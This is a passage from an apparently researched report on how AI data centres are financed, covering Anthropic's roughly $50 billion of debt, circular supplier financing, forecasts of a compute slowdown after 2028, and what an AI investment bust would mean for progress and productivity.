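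A rented data center often belongs to a special-purpose company, which exists only for that project. The company borrows money to build the data center and repays the lenders from the rent. If the rent stops, the lenders can claim the building but usually not the other assets of the companies behind the project. In the March draft of his paper, Van Nieuwerburgh estimated that debt often pays for 70 to 80 percent of the buildings and power equipment. A hyperscaler with little debt of its own may therefore use data centers that were built largely with borrowed money.

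### How Anthropic borrowed nearly $50 billion

AI developers find it harder to borrow because they are young and lack a long record of profits. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centers when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, and investors had agreed to provide much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped in spring 2026.

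The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than 1 gigawatt of TPUs, AI chips that Google designs with the chip company Broadcom. A special-purpose company called AI XPV Platform borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. It receives the loans in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so it never owes much more than it has spent on it. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.

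The lenders fall into three groups, and the first two have a guarantee from Broadcom.

| Group | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the equipment sold. Broadcom then covers any remaining losses of the first two groups, up to a reported $29 billion. Group B is repaid only after the others.

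The 2.75-point difference between A2 and B would be $660 million a year on A2's $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this difference as the most that Broadcom's guarantee could be worth, because A2's lenders are also repaid before B's.

The rates also show roughly how lenders saw the risk. An extra 2.75 points would compensate group B for about a one-in-40 chance each year of losing everything, or 12 percent over five years. Lenders usually also want some reward for bearing risk, so they probably thought the chance was lower.

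The other $15.2 billion pays for data centers at five sites. Special-purpose companies borrow to build them, then rent them to Fluidstack, a computing provider that serves Anthropic. Google promises to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Lenders to one of the sites, Lake Mariner, still charge 7.75 percent interest, perhaps because construction could run late and Google's guarantee has limits.

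Anthropic has taken on a $34.5 billion obligation. Repaying it in five equal annual payments at 6 percent interest would take about $8.2 billion a year, almost as much as the company's annualized revenue when it announced the plan. By October 2026, annualized revenue had reached $81 billion, and the same payments would have been about a tenth of it.

### Suppliers that fund their own customers

Broadcom and Google both benefit when Anthropic uses more TPUs, which gives them a reason to help it borrow. Critics call such arrangements circular financing because a supplier helps create demand for its own products.

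Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, although nobody outside the two companies has paid anything. If the developer finds enough customers, the chip maker's shares in it become valuable. If it doesn't, the chip maker has swapped $10 billion of chips for shares worth very little. Telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent money to their customers in the late 1990s and lost much of it when those customers failed.

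A guarantee is safer for the supplier than the arrangement in this example, since Broadcom pays only if something goes wrong. But if demand for AI fell so far that Anthropic could not pay for its TPUs, Broadcom would probably be selling fewer chips just when it had to cover Anthropic's debts.

Circular financing also makes demand look more widespread than it is. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle had $2 trillion of future sales under contract by spring 2026, up from $730 billion a year earlier. Mint reports that most of these contracts are for computing sold to developers like OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of the four companies' expected income therefore depends on a few developers finding customers or continuing to receive money from investors.

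### Have lenders judged the risk or hidden it?

Epoch AI takes the Anthropic deals as a sign that lenders understand the risk and accept it. Each special-purpose company holds one set of equipment, contracts and debts, so lenders can see what they are lending against. They lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee and charged more for it, as would be expected if they were pricing the risk. Epoch AI therefore thinks financing is unlikely to limit the growth of computing in the near term.

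Van Nieuwerburgh worries that the same structures hide risk. He told reporters that their opacity was "somewhat reminiscent of what happened in the subprime mortgage crisis", when losses on complicated home loans helped cause the recession of 2007–2009. He does not think a crisis is imminent and says strong demand could support the buildout. But he thinks heavy debt, uncertain demand and fast-changing technology could cause serious losses if expectations fall.

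Both could be right, because a lender can study one data center carefully and still not know how many other lenders rely on the same tenant. If 20 special-purpose companies each depend on OpenAI or Anthropic paying its bills, they could all get into trouble at once, and a bank or pension fund that lent to several of them would be less diversified than it seemed. The Anthropic deals are good evidence that lenders can price a single project, but not of how well anyone understands the total risk.

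### What the spending implies about expected growth

Wachter and Wachter assume the investment is sensible and calculate what companies must believe about AI, rather than asking whether AI will earn enough to justify the investment.

A sensible company buys equipment until the last piece earns just enough to cover its cost and a normal return. If the company suddenly wants several times as much equipment, it must expect that equipment to be more productive than before. Hyperscaler capex was $155 billion in 2022, and Wachter and Wachter estimate that it will reach about $1.1 trillion in 2027. In their model, that increase makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises to about 2.7 times its earlier level.

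If no more jumps follow, AI adds 5 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030 and makes up 8 percent of the economy. If more jumps of the same size follow, it adds as much as 58 points and makes up 39 percent. The higher results are much less reliable because they depend on an assumed 50 percent chance of another jump in each of two years.

In the model, this uncertainty also raises the extra return that investors want for holding shares instead of safe assets by about 3 percentage points. If data-center owners raised the return they wanted by the same amount, from 10 to 13 percent, the one-gigawatt campus would need about $21.3 billion of revenue a year instead of $18.8 billion.

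The method shows only what companies expect, and they may be wrong. It would have made railway and telecoms investors look equally well informed just before their busts. Hyperscalers may also be spending partly to protect their existing businesses. If Google fears that a rival's AI will take over its search business, it might accept a poor return on new data centers because losing that business would be worse. The model would then overstate how much new income Google expects.

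Even the model's lowest result is about three times the GDP gain in the Anthropic Institute's modest scenario. It amounts to roughly 1.2 percentage points of growth a year, while the US executives in the central-bank surveys expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by about 0.8 points a year. If those executives are right, the hyperscalers are building for more demand than their business customers will have.

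## What happens to AI progress if revenue falls short

If customers spend less on AI than data-center owners need, investors may cut back and models may improve more slowly. AI has improved largely because developers used much more compute each year. They got most of the added compute by spending more, which they can keep doing only if revenue eventually justifies it.

### Nesov's calculation

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, worked through this argument in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), comparing the systems developers use to train their largest models.

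| Year | Training system | Cost | Computing speed (2022 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, for GPT-4 | – | 1 |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | $4–5 billion | 14 |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips in Abilene, Texas | $22–28 billion | 160 |
| 2028, if the trend continues | – | $140 billion | 2,000 |
| 2030, if the trend continues | – | $770 billion | 25,000 |

A 160-fold increase in computing speed over four years is about 3.55-fold a year, a rate that would produce a 2,000-fold increase between 2022 and 2028. Each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing as it did the year before, and the rest of the growth comes from larger budgets. If budgets stopped growing in 2028, the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 22 years.

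Text could run short as well. Nesov estimates that an efficient model trained on the 2028 system would need about 1,400 trillion tokens of text, several times as many as Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, contains. Developers can reuse text, but the model learns less from each repetition.

Some readers of Nesov's post thought the slowdown would be milder. One said Nvidia's large profit margins might shrink, which would make data centers 30 to 60 percent cheaper. Nesov replied that even a 60 percent saving would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Another expected growth of about 1.56 times a year, based on how many chips factories could make rather than how much money developers had.

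### How the forecast looks in 2026

Nesov was roughly right about how fast spending would grow in 2026. In Nesov's figures, the cost of a training system grows by 135 percent a year. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that TrendForce, a market research firm, expects nine large American and Chinese cloud companies to spend 106 percent more in 2026 than in 2025.

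The 2028 system also still looks affordable. It would cost $140 billion, about 9 percent of the $1.5 trillion in AI capital spending that the bank UBS forecasts for that year (Asianet Newsable, *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*). The 2030 system is much less plausible. Analysts expect hyperscalers to spend roughly $2 trillion that year (Apollo, *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us*), and a single $770 billion system would take almost two fifths of that. It would also cost more than the roughly $750 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on all its computing through 2030 (Park, 2026, *KOSPI's 7-day rally derailed by OpenAI revenue concerns*).

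Nesov may have underestimated costs. The Abilene campus is designed to draw 1.2 gigawatts, so it would cost about $49 billion at the previous section's example price of about $41 billion per gigawatt. If costs are higher, spending would reach its limit sooner.

Nesov also doubted that reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models, would keep producing large gains. In early 2025 there was little public evidence that it would, but models trained this way have since gone from doing tasks that take people an hour or two to doing tasks that take a working week.

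### How much less compute would slow progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. Compute and the time horizon each grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute, so halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

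They applied this to OpenAI's own projection, in which its compute grows more slowly from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029, and would reach it at 80 percent reliability seven years later than on the old trend.

If Nesov's slowdown had the same effect on the recent pace, the time horizon would double about every 14 months instead of every 3.6. After a year, models could handle tasks 1.8 times as long, instead of ten times as long.

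The evidence for such a strict link between compute and AI progress is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on two families of models in which the larger models used more compute but much the same algorithms. Time horizons grew fairly steadily with compute, though the gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models. But METR studied Anthropic in 2026 and found that progress had sped up without faster growth in training compute, so other factors can change the pace, at least for a while.

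### Construction takes longer as projects grow

Compute could grow more slowly even if investors stayed optimistic. Epoch AI argues that investors will want to see what one round of spending earns before they fund a much larger one, and that each round of construction takes longer than the last.

| What the developer has to do | Investment | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
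| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center and power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to data center construction. Suppose a developer builds data centers costing $3 billion, $30 billion and $300 billion, and waits for each to open before starting the next. Using the middle of each range of construction times, the three projects take 8.5 years. On that schedule, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing in about 2035, instead of 2030, the date its growth rate at the time suggested.

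Some companies build much faster. Elon Musk's xAI finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days. Investors have also been less willing to wait for revenue than the argument assumes. Lenders agreed to provide much of the money for Anthropic's data centers before its revenue jumped. Early funding speeds up construction but makes mistakes more expensive, because companies commit to the next round before they know whether the last one paid off.

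### Can revenue keep growing this fast?

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) argues that AI revenue will probably keep growing but at a falling rate. Its main precedent is the internet. Internet companies' revenue roughly doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but growth then became about ten times slower. After inflation, revenue has doubled at most twice since 2000.

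Nvidia's sales showed a similar slowdown when Erdil wrote. Its annualized revenue had risen by a steady $20 billion each quarter since early 2023, so its percentage growth was shrinking. Revenue has since risen above that trend. Nvidia took in $81.6 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, according to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (Wang and Chen, 2026). That is about $326 billion a year, compared with about $270 billion if the earlier trend had continued.

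In Erdil's central forecast, the monthly growth rate falls by about 30 percent each time revenue doubles. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue of $131 billion grew by 8 percent in October 2026, a pace that would double it in nine months. If growth then slowed as Erdil forecasts, the next doubling would take 13 months and the one after that 18. Revenue would reach about $2.4 trillion by the end of 2032, roughly two thirds of what the projected US data centers need. If October was unusually good and the true rate is 5 percent a month, revenue would reach only about $1.2 trillion. Either result would be very large growth for the two companies but would still disappoint investors in the data centers.

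Erdil also noticed that AI revenue per chip had stayed roughly constant since ChatGPT's launch, at about $10,000 a year for each H100 or equivalent. Better models had not let companies charge more for each hour of computing, so revenue grew only as fast as the number of chips. If that is still true, a pause in building would limit revenue growth, which would make further building harder to justify.

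### Why progress might not slow much

Even with a fixed budget, developers would keep finding better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that these make training about 3.5 times as efficient each year. One reader of Nesov's post guessed, with low confidence, that if developers stopped adding compute and staff, this progress would slow to half its speed in two or three years. The table combines these estimates with Nesov's.

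| Stage | Growth in compute | Gain from algorithms | Combined yearly gain | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before budgets stop growing | 3.55 times | 3.5 times | 12.4 times | 100% |
| Just afterwards | 1.4 times | 3.5 times | 4.9 times | 63% |
| Two or three years later | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 2.6 times | 38% |
| Eventually, in Whitfill and colleagues' model | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 27% |

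The last column compares growth rates on a logarithmic scale, so at a pace of 50 percent, the same improvement takes twice as long. The slowdown is gradual but eventually large. The same reader expected that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until around 2031 or 2032.

AI developers could also survive on less outside money by cutting research. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent about $10 billion on computing. If serving customers cost 15 percent of revenue, as it did earlier in the year, the remaining $7.5 billion or so went mostly to research. Halving that remainder would have turned a $0.6 billion operating loss into a profit of about $3 billion.

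Cutting research would keep the company alive, but it is also how a revenue shortfall would slow AI progress. A developer that cut research while its rivals did not could lose its customers within months, as OpenAI's stalled revenue suggests. Cuts would be safer in a general slump, when rivals were making them too. Anthropic also could not cut spending quickly, because it has already committed to pay for much of its future computing.

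Rich companies may keep building for strategic reasons. Google, for example, might do so to protect its search business. UBS estimates that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX account for about 80 percent of AI capital spending, while smaller companies that rent out computing account for 8 percent. UBS therefore considers delays and mergers more likely than a collapse. But the large companies have less cash than before. NDTV Profit's *AI Spending Boom Nears Peak* reports that Amazon's cash flow was minus $35 billion in the September quarter and Alphabet's was minus $9 billion. Growth in Alphabet's search revenue, which helps pay for its data centers, fell from 19 percent in March to 12 percent in September.

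AI's help with AI research could make the biggest difference. Whitfill and colleagues leave this out by assuming that compute, not researchers' time, limits progress. Erdil largely agrees, because AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas, and many improvements work only in very large models. He gave a roughly 10 percent chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months without much more compute.

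METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that a smaller effect already exists. AI may have nearly doubled the pace of progress there. A speedup of that size would more than offset the first stage of the slowdown in the table, but only part of the last. Anthropic's compute was growing quickly at the time, though, so nobody knows how much AI would help a company whose compute had stopped growing.

### Is it already happening?

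In March 2026, Oracle and OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the Abilene campus from 1.2 to about 2 gigawatts. The Business Times' *Oracle and OpenAI end plans to expand flagship data centre* attributes the decision to difficult talks over financing and OpenAI's frequent changes to its forecasts of how much computing it would need. The magazine *Palladium* also cites changes in OpenAI's cash-flow forecasts.

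Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* gives more practical reasons. Power for the expansion was about a year away, a new generation of Nvidia chips was coming, and OpenAI had found capacity elsewhere. Oracle's larger agreement to develop 4.5 gigawatts for OpenAI remained in place. Meta considered renting the expansion site, and *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Microsoft took on the project later that month. So Abilene shows that one customer's finances can derail a project, but it doesn't show that demand for computing was falling. OpenAI's revenue also stalled only months later.

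OpenAI's latest funding round fits the argument better. The company cut its target from $30 billion to $20 billion and had secured $11 billion, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly lowers funding round target to USD 20 bln*. Some large investors were unenthusiastic, and OpenAI planned to raise part of the rest from wealthy individuals. Investors had grown wary of heavy spending on AI infrastructure, so doubts about revenue probably played a part. But the company is not about to run out of money. It says it has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to NDTV Profit, which would cover about three years of operating losses at the third-quarter rate if all of it is available to spend.

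Shares fell on 4 December 2026 after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was missing its revenue target. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, lost 2.4 percent, and Oracle's shares reached their lowest price in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). South Korea's main index, which depends heavily on two makers of memory chips, fell 5 percent.

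Revenue was the main trigger for the losses but not the only one. Nvidia fell 7.8 percent after senators questioned its chief executive about chips smuggled to China and a news report said the company would miss a deadline for filing its accounts. VietnamPlus' *Cổ phiếu công nghệ châu Á giảm mạnh do lo ngại mới* reports that rising interest rates had hurt technology shares since the middle of the year, but they can't explain that day's losses, because yields on US government bonds fell.

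The losses were also modest relative to recent gains. The Korean index had risen almost 20 percent in the previous seven sessions, and the Nasdaq still ended the week slightly higher, according to RTTNews' *Renewed AI Concerns Contribute To Significant Weakness On Wall Street* (2026). Anthropic gained 4.1 percent on the day, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*, which suggests some investors thought customers were switching suppliers rather than giving up on AI.

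### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Most analysts expect spending to grow quickly in 2027 and much more slowly in 2028. The forecasts below come from Asianet Newsable, Telecompaper, Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau* and a November report by China National Radio. They cover different groups of companies.

| Forecaster | Growth in 2027 | Growth in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
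| JPMorgan | Nearly 100% | Close to zero |
| TrendForce | 60% | – |
| Goldman Sachs | 50% | – |
| UBS | 40% | 7% |
| Entext | About 25% | – |
| Morgan Stanley | – | 12% |
| Capital Economics | – | −10% |

Forecasters have been too cautious before. Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* reports that in July, UBS expected hyperscalers' spending to grow by only 25 percent in 2027. TrendForce recently raised its forecast for that year from 50 percent. The slowdown in 2028 could also be smaller or later than analysts now expect.

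Analysts mostly attribute the slowdown to borrowing costs and equipment shortages. Economists at Pantheon Macroeconomics, quoted by Mint, point to shortages of advanced chips, electrical equipment, grid capacity and construction workers, and to higher borrowing costs. The investment bank Jefferies emphasises lenders' caution. Since October, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta have had to pay higher interest relative to government bonds, and insurance against an Oracle default has become more expensive. JPMorgan thinks debt markets are approaching the limit of what they can absorb.

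Revenue matters indirectly, because lenders would worry less if they were sure customers would pay. Cloud companies' sales do not yet show a shortage of customers. In the third quarter, revenue grew by 103 percent at Google Cloud and 48 percent at Microsoft's Azure. UBS says it would expect a turning point if AI developers' revenue slowed meaningfully, if customers left more cloud computing idle, or if cheaper AI failed to attract enough extra use. OpenAI's stall may be an example of the first, though Anthropic was still growing in October.

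If spending growth slowed, the supply of computing would still grow quickly for a while, because companies add new chips to the ones they already have. Suppose they bought 100 units of computing in 2025, and each dollar buys 40 percent more computing every year. If spending grows by 106 percent in 2026, as TrendForce expects, then by 40 percent in 2027 and 7 percent in 2028, as UBS expects, companies would buy about 290 units in 2026, 570 in 2027 and 850 in 2028. The total installed since the start of 2025 would rise from about 950 units at the end of 2027 to 1,800 a year later, almost doubling even though spending grew by only 7 percent.

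Companies also raise money well before they use it. In JPMorgan's words, "funding in 2027 is really for 2028". A funding shortage that began in 2027 might therefore not leave developers noticeably short of compute until 2029.

### What earlier busts left behind

Investors in earlier technologies often lost their money, but the technology stayed in use. After the panic of 1893, companies that owned about a quarter of US railway track went bankrupt, but most of their trains kept running. Global Crossing, which built a worldwide network of fibre-optic cables, went bankrupt in 2002, and other companies used its cables for many years. They could send more data through the same cables by replacing the equipment at each end.

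Data centers would hold their value less well, because most of their cost is computing equipment that ages within years. Buildings and power connections can last for decades, but Palladium points out that even those lose some value when new chips need different cooling or more power.

For a few years, though, a crash could make computing very cheap. A new one-gigawatt campus costs $41 billion and must earn about $9.4 billion a year after running costs to repay its owner with a 10 percent return. Suppose the owner goes bankrupt and a buyer pays $8.4 billion for the chips, which have four useful years left, and $6.5 billion for everything else. The buyer would need only about $3.9 billion a year to earn the same return, so it could charge much less than the first owner and still make a profit.

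Trained models would also survive. Once a model has been trained, someone can keep running it as long as customers cover the computing costs. If its developer failed, a company that bought the developer's models would have good reason to keep selling access to the best ones, and people could keep using any model they had already downloaded. The models would become dated because their training data wouldn't cover later events, but many could still look up newer information.

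People would also keep what they had learned about using AI, and firms would keep the tools and procedures they had built around it. This part of the investment lasts longest, and much of it does not belong to the companies that would go bankrupt.

Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the industry. They see more risk in highly valued AI developers, speculative data-center projects and low-profit applications than in the largest infrastructure companies, which already earn a lot. A crash that followed this pattern would affect who owns the models and chips more than whether people could use them.

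### New models or productivity?

An investment slump would probably delay new models without ending the productivity gains from existing ones. Wider use of the models available in mid-2026 could still add perhaps half a percentage point a year to GDP growth without another large training run. The slump itself would reduce growth, by about half a percentage point in the first year in Furman's simulation, and by more if it spread to the banks.

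The computer boom is an encouraging precedent, because it outlasted the collapse in internet shares. But computers kept improving rapidly throughout that bust, so firms were not relying on the technology of 1999. If AI models improved much more slowly, firms would eventually run out of new ways to use them profitably. The cost of AI might also fall more slowly once the bankrupt companies' chips wore out, since past declines depended heavily on new models.

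A slump would therefore most weaken forecasts that depend on much better models, such as the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. It would have less effect on forecasts of about half a percentage point of extra growth, which depend mainly on people using AI more. If spending levelled off in 2028, developers would still have far more compute in 2029 than they have now, and most of the lost progress would come after 2030.
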